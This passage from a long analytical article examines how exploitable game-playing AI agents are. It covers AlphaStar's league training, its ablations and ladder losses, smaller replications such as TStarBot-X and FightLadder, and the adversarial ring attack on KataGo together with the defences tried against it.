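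This rule can also waste games, because an agent that loses nearly every time learns little. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1 - x)$, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. With three possible opponents, the rules divide the games as follows:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
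| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The weighting matters most when an exploit is rare. In a league of 100 frozen copies, an agent might beat 99 of them 95% of the time but beat the last one, an exploiter, only 30% of the time. With equal shares, the agent would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games and win 94% overall, so its losses to the exploiter would do little to change how it plays. With $(1-x)^2$ weighting, the exploiter takes up 66% of the games. Its share falls to 50% once the agent wins half of its games against the exploiter, and to 1% once the agent beats it as often as the others.

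Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to training for the worst case instead of the average. That is close to minimising exploitability, but the worst case here is the worst opponent in the league, so the rule does not train agents against strategies that no agent in the league has found.

### What happened when DeepMind left parts out

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in smaller experiments, with both sides playing Protoss on a single map. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, about 5% of the training an agent received in the full league. They rated agents on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the strongest built-in bot they tested scores 603. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, so the rating partly measures how well an agent handles specialist attacks.

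| Agents in the league | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

Main agents trained without any exploiters were rated 284 points lower than those trained in the full league. The paper gives two versions of its rating formula, and depending on which is used, the full league's main agents would win 67% or 76% of games against those trained alone.

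The last column, relative population performance, measures robustness to exploitation. It is how often one league beats another when each plays its best mix of agents, given the other's choice. Adding the exploiters raised this score from 6% to 62%. But the score measures the whole league, including the exploiters, so part of the gain may come from better attackers rather than from main agents that are harder to exploit. The main agents' higher rating is more direct evidence about AlphaStar itself.

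Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents for main agents trained without exploiters. Plain self-play did surprisingly well on strength. The researchers also recorded each agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,519 | 46% |
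| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by plain self-play was rated only 21 points below one trained on the mixture. Yet at a typical point in training, it lost more than half its games against some older version of itself, a weakness that the rating alone did not reveal. The mixture kept the strength and removed most of the forgetting, which gives some support to OpenAI's choice to include older opponents in Five's training.

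Human data mattered more than anything else in these tests. An agent that learned without it reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's very easy built-in bot. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitating network raised the rating to only 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. The agent therefore gained much more from reinforcement learning when training also kept it close to the variety of human play.

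Letting AlphaStar act faster unexpectedly made it weaker. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. When DeepMind doubled the limit, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and when it removed the limit, to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training on controlling units more precisely instead of learning varied strategies. The agents that beat MaNa in December 2018 had looser limits than 22 actions per five seconds, won largely through precise control, and rarely moved beyond basic units. The experiment makes it more likely that the looser limits were connected to this style of play.

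### Signs of robustness in the full league

DeepMind also trained 17 agents outside the league to follow strategies it had picked by hand, such as an early attack with cannons or an early move to aircraft. The main agents never trained against these 17, but beat a steadily growing share of them during the 44 days. This is good evidence against narrow overfitting to the league, but weaker evidence about what an inventive human would do, because DeepMind chose strategies people already knew.

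Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the Protoss agents in the league, where each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 200 cycles involved only main agents, and about 3 million involved at least one exploiter, an agent whose purpose was to attack other agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so a rating that compared only main agents would have looked almost perfectly transitive.

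The main exploiters got weaker relative to the league as training went on, probably partly because the main agents were becoming more robust, as Vinyals and colleagues suggest. Every main exploiter also restarted from the same network trained on human games and had less than a day to catch up with main agents that kept all their training, so by the last weeks it had to close a much larger gap in the same time. It may have failed to find exploits because few were left, or because it never became good enough at the rest of the game to use them.

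### What a smaller league could not do

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce the league with much less hardware. They simplified the problem by training only Zerg against Zerg on one map, with the full view of the map that AlphaStar had in December 2018.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training and running the networks | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 GPUs |
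| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Games running at once | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Length of training | 44 days | 57 days |

Overall, Tencent's system generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from it at about 1/30.

A scaled-down copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, failed to produce varied strategies. Each time Han and colleagues ran it, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, with either Zerglings or Roaches, both basic Zerg units. The rest of the league also built few kinds of unit, even though the agents were still improving against one another.

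The exploiters were the main difficulty. Training them for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days each time, and with fewer steps they could not catch up with the main agent. An exploiter that never wins gives the main agent nothing to learn from, so it fails to expose the main agent's weaknesses.

Han and colleagues got around this by giving the exploiters a head start. They trained six versions of the human-imitating network on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as attacking with workers at the start, and some exploiters began from these versions. Rather than starting over, an exploiter could also continue from an earlier exploiter that was winning 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. Strategies in that range still worked but needed improvement. Han and colleagues also wrote a few rules to steer the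 main agent's learning, for instance towards suitable defences after it had seen enemy aircraft.

The final agents won 35 of 36 games against four people ranked Master or Grandmaster, the two highest ranks on the ladder. The one loss was to a Grandmaster who played five games and said the agent was "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking". In a statement that Vinyals and colleagues print, TLO said that the later AlphaStar, now that it had a limited camera view, also did not always catch everything when he did several things at once. But TStarBot-X could see the whole map, so a limited camera cannot explain its trouble with several places at once. This slightly supports the view that MaNa's drops worked for some reason other than the camera.

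Even in the improved league, the main agent still had exploitable weaknesses on the last day. It won more than half of its games against almost all of the 583 agents in the league's history, but not against a few of the newest exploiters. This is expected because exploiters find a weakness before the main agent fixes it, so any weakness not yet fixed when the developers stop training and freeze the main agent will remain.

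Han and colleagues also examined the replays of AlphaStar's games against people. In games between two Zerg players, AlphaStar's Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens as fighting units. The researchers warn that these statistics may be biased, but see them as a sign that variety is hard to maintain when both sides play Zerg. If so, even the full-sized league left its main agent with a narrow style in that match-up, although a narrow style isn't necessarily easy to exploit.

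Later researchers have tried to make the search more efficient. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), for example, proposes a way to train exploiters on less data in a league like AlphaStar's. Zhang and colleagues list two other studies, from 2021 and 2024, that improved league training.

### Testing a trained agent with a fresh exploiter

The clearest way to check whether a league has removed an agent's exploitable weaknesses is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Li and colleagues did this with agents trained to play Street Fighter II on FightLadder, their research platform for fighting games. Both sides controlled Ryu and saw only the screen image. The league had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen.

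For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other agents by simpler methods. In independent learning, two agents simply learn at the same time by playing each other. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, builds up a population by training each new agent against a mix of the earlier ones. The results for agents on the left and right sides of the screen were:

| Training method | Best rating (left / right) | Fresh exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
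|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponents only | not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced the highest-rated agent on the left, 600 points above independent learning, using about 14 times as many training steps. But a fresh exploiter still beat the league's agents about 94% of the time, so their exploitability was at least 0.88 out of 1. The differences in the last column are mostly within the variation between training runs, which was up to 5 percentage points. The league therefore made its agents much stronger without making them clearly harder to exploit.

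People could beat the agents too. Li and colleagues report that simple strategies, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment, defeated them "rather consistently". Li and colleagues don't give win rates or the number of players, so this is weaker evidence than the trained exploiters provide, but it suggests that some of the weaknesses were easy to find and use.

These results are weaker evidence about AlphaStar than the 94% might suggest, because the fighting-game league was tiny and had no human games to learn from. Its agents weren't especially strong either, since the game's hardest built-in opponent had a higher rating than the league's agent on the right. TStarBot-X had already shown that a small league can fail where a large one works. The Street Fighter result does show that adding exploiters to the training does not by itself make an agent hard to exploit.

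The Pokémon agents in *VGC-Bench* trained without exploiters. They learned from self-play and related methods, some of them after imitating human players. The researchers trained opponents that beat these agents about 100% of the time. These opponents started from a network that had imitated human games, because one that starts by playing randomly may never win. AlphaStar's exploiters also started from human-like play, and the Pokémon result suggests that this is a good starting point for finding weaknesses.

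The Pokémon agents also beat one another in a cycle. An agent trained by fictitious play beat a version that had first imitated people by 83 games to 17. That version beat a third agent, trained against a calculated mix of earlier ones, also by 83 to 17, and the third agent beat the first by 62 to 38. The highest-rated agent won all five games against an intermediate human player and two of five against an advanced one. Strong players still learned to beat it over a run of games.

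Vinyals and colleagues do not report training a new exploiter against the final, frozen AlphaStar. Such an exploiter could have had weeks to attack a fixed target, whereas the exploiters in the league had less than a day against one that kept learning. AlphaStar was probably harder to exploit than the Street Fighter and Pokémon agents because it had far more training, human data and practice against exploiters. Nobody has published a measurement of this, however. When DeepMind announced the final version, MaNa said that as a professional he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

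## AlphaStar's losses to players on the StarCraft II ladder

MaNa knew he was playing AlphaStar when he beat it live, and he had had five weeks to think about it, but most people who played the next version did not know what they were playing. Korzekwa reports that on 10 July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft II, announced that an experimental AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder. It would play only against people who had opted in, which most players did.

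### The conditions

DeepMind entered three agents, one for each race, and each agent was a single network. The ladder's matchmaking system picked their opponents and maps as it does for everyone else. Blizzard had changed the maps a few weeks earlier, so the agents played on only four of the seven current maps, the ones they had trained on. Human players can also rule out up to three maps.

The agents could take at most 22 actions per five seconds, including camera movements. They reacted about 110 milliseconds after seeing something and chose how long to wait before looking again, on average 370 milliseconds. For enemy units outside the camera view, they received only the owner, type and position. But they could select their own units anywhere on the map and read facts that people have to infer, such as the armour upgrades of an enemy in view.

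*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) calls this a "fake camera". Liu had built a small reproduction of AlphaStar and studied the replays of its final version. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and approved them, thought they made the game fair.

DeepMind tested the agents at three points in training. Vinyals and colleagues give ratings for the first and last versions, but say only that the middle one was in the top 0.5% of players. A player posted the middle version's ratings in *AlphaStar paper is out*, a thread on Blizzard's American forum.

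| Version | League training | Games per race | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (imitation only) | None | 30 | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 |
| Mid (ratings from the forum) | 27 days | 60 | 6,066 | 5,621 | 5,920 |
| Final | 44 days | 30 | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 |

### What the final agents won and lost

The final agents won 61 of their 90 games. Vinyals and colleagues break the results down by the opponent's race, given here as wins–losses:

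| AlphaStar's race | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25–5 | 11–3 | 4–0 | 10–2 |
| Terran | 18–12 | 4–4 | 4–3 | 10–5 |
| Zerg | 18–12 | 8–6 | 5–5 | 5–1 |

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range. About 90,000 people had a rank on the European server, so by the paper's percentiles roughly 60 of them were rated above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. DeepMind calculated the ratings itself, by finding the rating that made each agent's results most likely under Blizzard's model. As a check, it ran the same calculation on TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with Blizzard's own figure of 6,336. TLO was rated above all three agents.

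Thirty games give only a rough rating. If an agent wins 18 of 30, its true win rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. By the paper's approximate formula, that is a margin of about 260 rating points either way. The Zerg agent's apparent decline between the middle and final versions is much smaller than that, so it may be chance.

An agent that wins 60% of its games should be rated about 140 points above its typical opponent, which puts the Terran agent's opponents at around 5,900 and the Zerg and Protoss agents' opponents at around 5,700. A player with either rating is in the top 0.5% of the server. Liu lists the Protoss agent's first eight opponents as four Grandmasters and four Masters, and it lost only to one of the Grandmasters. So most of AlphaStar's 29 losses were to people who could be expected to win a good share of games against it without any trick.

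Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar's win rate with the gap in rating between it and each opponent. The win rate closely followed the predictions of Blizzard's model, as it did for human players rated above 6,000. If many weaker players had known a way to beat AlphaStar, it would have lost to them more often than the model predicts. The close match is therefore some evidence that no such method was in common use, although a rare one could easily have been absent from 90 games. If one player in 50 used a tactic that always beat a particular agent, the agent would have a 55% chance of not meeting it in 30 games.

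### How players recognised the accounts

DeepMind ran the middle version of AlphaStar on three accounts, one per race. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The players then watched the replays and saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

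Players recognized AlphaStar after about 50 games. DeepMind stopped the test while the ratings were still rising. Vinyals and colleagues report 60 games per race for this version, so a few of the last games may have been against players who knew they were facing AlphaStar.

For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly. Each account started with a rating drawn at random from the rating estimates for the middle version. An agent that starts without a rating has to beat many much weaker players as it climbs the ladder, and a new account that does so attracts attention.

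Strong players often use unreadable names, so such a name was not suspicious in itself. The replay page *Map* on Spawning Tool has a game from 22 July 2019 in which a Protoss account called "IIIIIIIlllll" beat a player in Diamond, the rank below Master, in just over five minutes. The uploader identified the winner as AlphaStar.

Players could also be badly wrong about whether they had faced AlphaStar. In *AlphaStar in the Ladder*, a thread on Blizzard's European forum, a player in Gold, a middle rank, thought that two of his first five games had been against an AI, because one opponent almost never clicked the same command several times the way people do, and the other had countered his attacks unusually well. AlphaStar played only 360 games in the whole test, so one player is very unlikely to have met it twice in five games.

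### What the anonymity hid

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a blind experiment with roughly stable conditions because people who know they are playing a machine may try tactics they would never use against a person. The result would then no longer show where the machine ranks among ladder players.

An exploit usually depends on knowing who the opponent is. A player who always chooses paper against a bot that favours rock, for instance, needs to know when he is facing that bot.

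AlphaStar's agents were very predictable to anyone who could recognise them. Liu found that the Protoss agent opened every game by harassing the enemy's workers with two Adepts, which are light ground units, and then with Oracles, whatever the opponent's race. The Zerg agent built an early second base and then attacked with Ravagers in 93% of its games. Liu sees this as a sign of dull strategy, which he attributes to league training because it teaches an agent the best response to one particular mix of opponents.

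If one opening does best on average against the whole ladder, an agent will win most often by playing it every time, as long as its opponents don't know to expect it. That predictability becomes a liability when the next opponent has watched the agent's last ten games, as professionals do before a match. One poster in the American forum thread called the ratings "a high water mark" that would fall quickly once players knew what they were up against. Another wrote that tens of thousands of games are played on the ladder every day, and that AlphaStar would have needed to play thousands before anyone had a reason to prepare for it.

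Both are plausible but untested. Ladder players adapt to common strategies, so they would also have little chance to adapt to a human with an unusual style who played only 30 games. However, a human who kept losing to one counter would change strategy, which a frozen agent could not do.

### Four losses

DeepMind published the replays of all of AlphaStar's ladder games. Liu watched the 90 replays of the final version and describes four losses in detail. He does not name the opponents, who were presumably around the level described above.

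In a game between two Protoss players, the human used a cannon rush, a strategy of secretly building a Pylon, which powers other buildings, near the enemy base and then advancing with Photon Cannons, which are defensive towers. AlphaStar had learned the usual response of destroying the buildings with workers before the first cannon is finished, but this player squeezed two Pylons and a cannon into a narrow space. AlphaStar's workers split up among them, the cannon survived, and AlphaStar lost.

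Another human beat the Zerg agent with a rush of Spine Crawlers, Zerg towers that can uproot themselves and walk. Only Zerg players can build them, so this was the agent's one loss to a Zerg player. The agent scouted only with Overlords, which are slow flying units, and never with a worker. Liu thinks this is why it lost to early attacks.

A Terran player was close to losing to AlphaStar's Zerg agent when he began to build Battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map. He kept teleporting them into AlphaStar's bases, where they killed workers and Overlords. AlphaStar's lead disappeared as the fleet grew. By the end, AlphaStar was flying its unarmed Overlords into the Battlecruisers.

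The strangest loss was a base trade, in which both armies ignore each other and attack the enemy's buildings. AlphaStar had 135 supply, StarCraft's measure of the size of a player's forces, to the human's 38. But a player loses when all their buildings are destroyed, and the human destroyed AlphaStar's faster and kept his own hidden while AlphaStar's units wandered around the map. AlphaStar did not put up a new building out of the way, and it lost.

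Liu's conclusion that AlphaStar had not learned the rule for winning seems too strong, given that its agents won two thirds of their games against players like these. A likelier explanation is that a side with over three times the enemy's forces nearly always won in training however it played, so AlphaStar had little reason to learn to search for the last building or hide one of its own.

Three of these losses seem to have come from play unlike what AlphaStar met in training. The base trade and the Battlecruisers led to situations it seemed to have rarely encountered, and the cannon rush was a slight variation on a tactic it knew. The Spine Crawler loss was more ordinary, although Liu calls the tactic novel, because any player who builds a second base early and scouts slowly takes a risk that opponents sometimes punish.

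Liu describes the other 25 losses too briefly to place them in either group. Many were probably ordinary defeats, given how good the opponents were, but a strong player would have to study the replays to sort them.

### Errors that players noticed

Liu also describes mistakes that lasted for minutes. In one game, the Protoss agent attacked a Zerg player who had Lurkers, which attack from underground and stay invisible unless the enemy has a detector, such as a Protoss Observer. AlphaStar's army repeatedly advanced, took damage and retreated. It could have built a detector but never did. AlphaStar had some information about the Lurkers, because its list of units included invisible enemies within its camera view, though with most of their details hidden.

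In another game, a Zerg player spread creep, the living ground cover that Zerg buildings grow on, over the place where AlphaStar, playing Terran, tried to put its second base. Terran players cannot build on creep. AlphaStar kept trying for about five minutes, but the game rejected the order each time.

Players who discussed the results named three weaknesses in particular: walls, air armies and the move into the late game. The replays support some of these claims more than others.

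Strong players often use buildings to narrow or close the entrance to their base. AlphaStar's failure to do this did not clearly cause any of the four losses, but AlphaStar had trouble with opponents' walls. When a Terran player blocked his entrance with Supply Depots, AlphaStar's Zerglings ran back and forth in front of the depots instead of attacking them. Similarly, its Dark Templars kept trying to reach a cannon surrounded by workers. Dark Templars can only hit adjacent targets, so they needed to kill a worker first.

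The Battlecruiser game supports the complaint about air armies, but it is only one game. A poster in the American forum thread describes another game, in which AlphaStar destroyed a Protoss player's two main bases and then withdrew. The player still had a fourth base, where he was gathering warships called Void Rays. AlphaStar never looked for it and kept making Roaches, which cannot shoot at aircraft. The poster doesn't say who won.

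The late-game weakness is the best supported, since both the Battlecruiser game and the base trade went wrong after AlphaStar had been ahead. Training may explain this. Games between agents that attack early and control their units well may often end before either side has an advanced army, which would leave little practice at fighting one.

### Applying the three tests

No player is known to have beaten the same agent twice with the same method, so none of these losses passes the repetition test. The matchmaking system chose the opponents, and a player who won could not request a rematch. Some errors did recur within a game, as they had against MaNa. AlphaStar kept jumping its Battlecruisers in and kept walking its army into the Lurkers, so these errors were unlikely to be random.

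Replays of AlphaStar's final version came out on 30 October 2019, after its ladder games had finished, so players who found a weakness in the replays could not test it against AlphaStar on the ladder. The Battlecruiser tactic would have been the best one to copy, since building Battlecruisers is a normal part of Terran play and many players could have tried it.

The error test gives clearer results. Grandmasters know to use a detector against invisible attackers and to put up another building when they are losing their last ones, so the Lurker and base-trade games contain errors that a competent human would not make. The Spine Crawler game fails the test, and the cannon rush is a borderline case because good players also lose to cannon rushes and AlphaStar at least tried the right defence.

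The ladder games include several probable exploits, but none has been proven. DeepMind could have tested them more easily than anyone else by letting the players who had beaten AlphaStar play the same agent again, this time knowing what it was.

### Did AlphaStar win on execution?

DeepMind claims that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races under conditions close to those of human players. Critics mostly accept the ratings but dispute what they measure. They argue that AlphaStar won by controlling its units better than people can and that it barely reacted to what its opponents were doing.

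The evidence that AlphaStar was simply too fast is weak. In the Protoss agent's games, Liu counts an average of 182 effective actions a minute for AlphaStar and 154 for its opponents, excluding repeated clicks that change nothing. He then subtracts camera movements, which widens the gap to 124 against 78. But DeepMind notes that the game's action counter does not include camera movements, so Liu probably subtracted actions that had never been counted. If so, AlphaStar's average was only about 18% higher. Humans also had much higher peaks, reaching up to 1,814 effective actions a minute against the Protoss agent's 587.

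One of DeepMind's smaller experiments supports the same conclusion. An agent trained with half the normal action limit was rated 1,536, almost the same as the 1,540 of an agent with the full limit. The rating clearly fell only at a quarter of the limit, to 1,419.

The critics have a better argument about precision, because AlphaStar never misclicked. Liu describes a game in which Zerglings got in among its workers. Most people would have run away, but AlphaStar fought back with the workers, pulled each injured one out in time, and lost none. Liu believes it chose risky plans like this because it could rely on perfect control, and he suggests training agents that make deliberate errors 5% to 20% of the time. This would show how much of AlphaStar's strength came from its accuracy.

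Liu's replays show that the ladder agents scouted to varying degrees, although a commenter on Korzekwa's article wrote that they didn't scout at all. The Protoss agent scouted in most games. The Terran agent rarely did, except against other Terrans, when it sent a worker around its base to look for hidden barracks. The Zerg agent scouted with its Overlords.

It is harder to tell whether AlphaStar used what it saw. Liu reports that it repeated air raids that had achieved little, and that when it lost its second base early, it rebuilt in a distant place where its workers were easy to attack. He says it had no plan B. TLO, however, praised AlphaStar's judgement of its position and its sense of exactly when to start or leave a fight.

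These views are compatible. AlphaStar decided whether to fight the army in front of it many times in every training game, and it did this very well. Changing its whole army in response to a change in the opponent's takes several minutes to have an effect, and the replays show AlphaStar repeatedly failing at this. MaNa had similarly complained in January that AlphaStar tended not to develop more advanced units.

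Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher and one of the paper's peer reviewers, similarly told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game so far but had weaknesses, including against strategies it had not seen before.

### Open games at BlizzCon

BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, took place in the same week that DeepMind published its results, and visitors could play AlphaStar there (Digital Trends, 2019). Unlike players on the ladder, they knew they were facing AlphaStar, so their games came close to testing it against informed opponents. Neither DeepMind nor Blizzard appears to have published how many games were played or who won.

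The only recorded result against a professional comes from a TL.net thread started by franzji (2019), where a participant, linking to tweets by TLO, reported that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1. Serral, a Finnish Zerg player, had won the world championship the year before. According to another participant, he could not use his own equipment or set up his own hotkeys (keyboard shortcuts). That is a serious handicap in a game where good players give several orders a second.

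The participants also disagreed about the races. The first report said both sides played Zerg, but someone else thought Protoss was involved. If both did play Zerg, the result fits the ladder record, where the Zerg agent won five of its six games against Zerg players. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar built only a few kinds of fighting unit in this match-up, so its narrow style was working well.

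AlphaStar won four of its five games against Serral, but five games are too few to measure its strength well. At 95% confidence, its chance of beating him under those conditions was at least 34%, so Serral could still be the better player. The thread does not cover how he won his one game or whether he was looking for a weakness.

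## How the real-time cases compare with the exploits found in Go

Go programs have faced much longer attacks than AlphaStar did. Serral played AlphaStar five times, and the ladder players who beat it could not ask for a rematch. Anyone can download the strongest public Go programs and play them as often as they like, and since 2020 researchers have also trained agents to exploit them.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest public program when these studies began, learned by self-play. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar acted directly on their networks' output, but KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move and judges where they lead. The amount of search is measured in visits per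 move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

### Passing too early

Timbers and colleagues carried out the first of these attacks, on a Go agent that they had trained in the same way as DeepMind's AlphaZero. Even without search, the agent's network won every game against two older Go programs. They froze the agent and trained an exploiter against it that could consult the agent's network while planning its own moves. The exploiter learned to win however much the agent searched, but it took much longer to find the weakness when the agent searched more.

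The exploiter won through the computer's end-of-game scoring, on nearly full boards where both players passed. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the agent had encountered such boards only at the start of its training and had since forgotten that they were losing. The agent's network also gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it. In one position, enough search lowered the agent's estimate from a certain win to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent still passed.

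Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found much the same weakness in KataGo. Their exploiter could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its parameters. Because it started out playing at random, they trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win. After training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. The exploit no longer worked once KataGo searched 32 visits per move.

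Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new exploiter found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring attack

The second exploiter starts by placing a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring if it acted in time, but it misjudges the danger. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

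More search reduced the exploiter's win rate only slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five winnable positions that KataGo had gone on to lose and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

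The exploiter played over 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked as a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. KataGo beats professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and novices beat the exploiter. Wang and colleagues look for a loop like this before they call something an attack, because otherwise training a stronger program would count as an attack.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the exploiter's games, then used it without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest bot there at the time. He also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. With a nine-stone head start, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when they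 used 100,000 visits of search per move.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The exploiter had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best players almost never beat. People adapted the method better than the exploiter did, and used it to beat both programs as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

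KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and later added more positions that players had found. The original exploiter soon stopped winning, even when KataGo used only 32 visits of search per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the new version, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

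Tseng and colleagues went on to test three defences, training new exploiters against each:

| Defence | New exploiter's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

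The win rates in the table can't be compared directly, because each exploiter trained for a different length of time and the defenders searched different amounts. KataGo did become harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the exploiter that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits.

One exploiter found a weakness unrelated to rings: it got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but did worse against deeper search.

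In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an exploiter, then trained the exploiter to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. By the end KataGo could beat every earlier exploiter, but the ninth still often beat it. A separate exploiter that had never played the intermediate versions was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. It won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

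The third defence tested an idea from KataGo's developer, that the weakness might come from the program's convolutional network. Such a network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, so it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and this rule might fail for a ring that closes a long way off. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of the best humans, but the ring attack still beat it. The researchers think self-play is the likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. KataGo's website reported in September 2026 that its public training run was going well with new transformer models, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that the change alone will remove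 the weakness.

A defender can learn to stop one particular attack with little computing power. Finding the attacks took much more, because training the exploiters over the nine rounds used 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the ring attack with the ten-win team's method in the Arena, MaNa's drop and the losses on the ladder.

| | KataGo | OpenAI Five (Arena) | AlphaStar (MaNa) | AlphaStar (ladder) |
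|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the weakness | An algorithm; people then copied it | Five people | One professional | Individual players, most of them unaware that they were facing AlphaStar |
| Access to the agent | Unlimited games, and queries to its network | Public games for 78 hours | One game, after five against earlier agents | Games set by the matchmaking system |
| Frozen agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
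| Repeatability | 973 wins in 1,000 games; 14 in 15 for Pelrine | Ten wins in a row | Several times in one game | Some errors recurred within a game |
| Transfer to other players | Yes | Unknown | Impossible to test | Impossible to test |
| Transfer to other agents | At least four | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Superhuman | Yes, by a wide margin | Probably, under restricted rules | Unclear | No |
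| Search during play | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fix | Several, all partial | None known | New training league, but no rematch | None known |

The ring attack meets all three criteria for an exploit. It works repeatedly, other people have copied it, and the program makes a mistake that a competent human would avoid. The strongest case in the real-time games, the ten-win team, clearly meets only two of these criteria.

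The statistics from human play are closer than the table suggests. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, so at 95% confidence his true win rate against that bot was at least 72%. The ten-win team's minimum was 74% before correcting for luck and between 33% and 53% after. Pelrine's record needs less correction because he was testing a method he had already learned from the exploiter's games, and the exploiter's thousand games show that the method works.

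### Where the cases are alike

In each of the clearer cases, an agent responded badly to a situation that probably came up rarely in self-play. KataGo let the exploiter capture its rings of stones, Five left its ancient open to a quick attack, and AlphaStar kept marching its army home to meet the same transport. Because the agents kept responding in the same way, the players could repeat an exploit without needing to surprise them.

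The evidence that these exploits worked because they were rare in training is stronger in Go than in the other two games. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original exploiter stopped working. For Five and AlphaStar, the rarity of the winning tactics in training is only an inference. The one similar test involved OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot, which began to avoid charging the enemy's wand after OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to its training.

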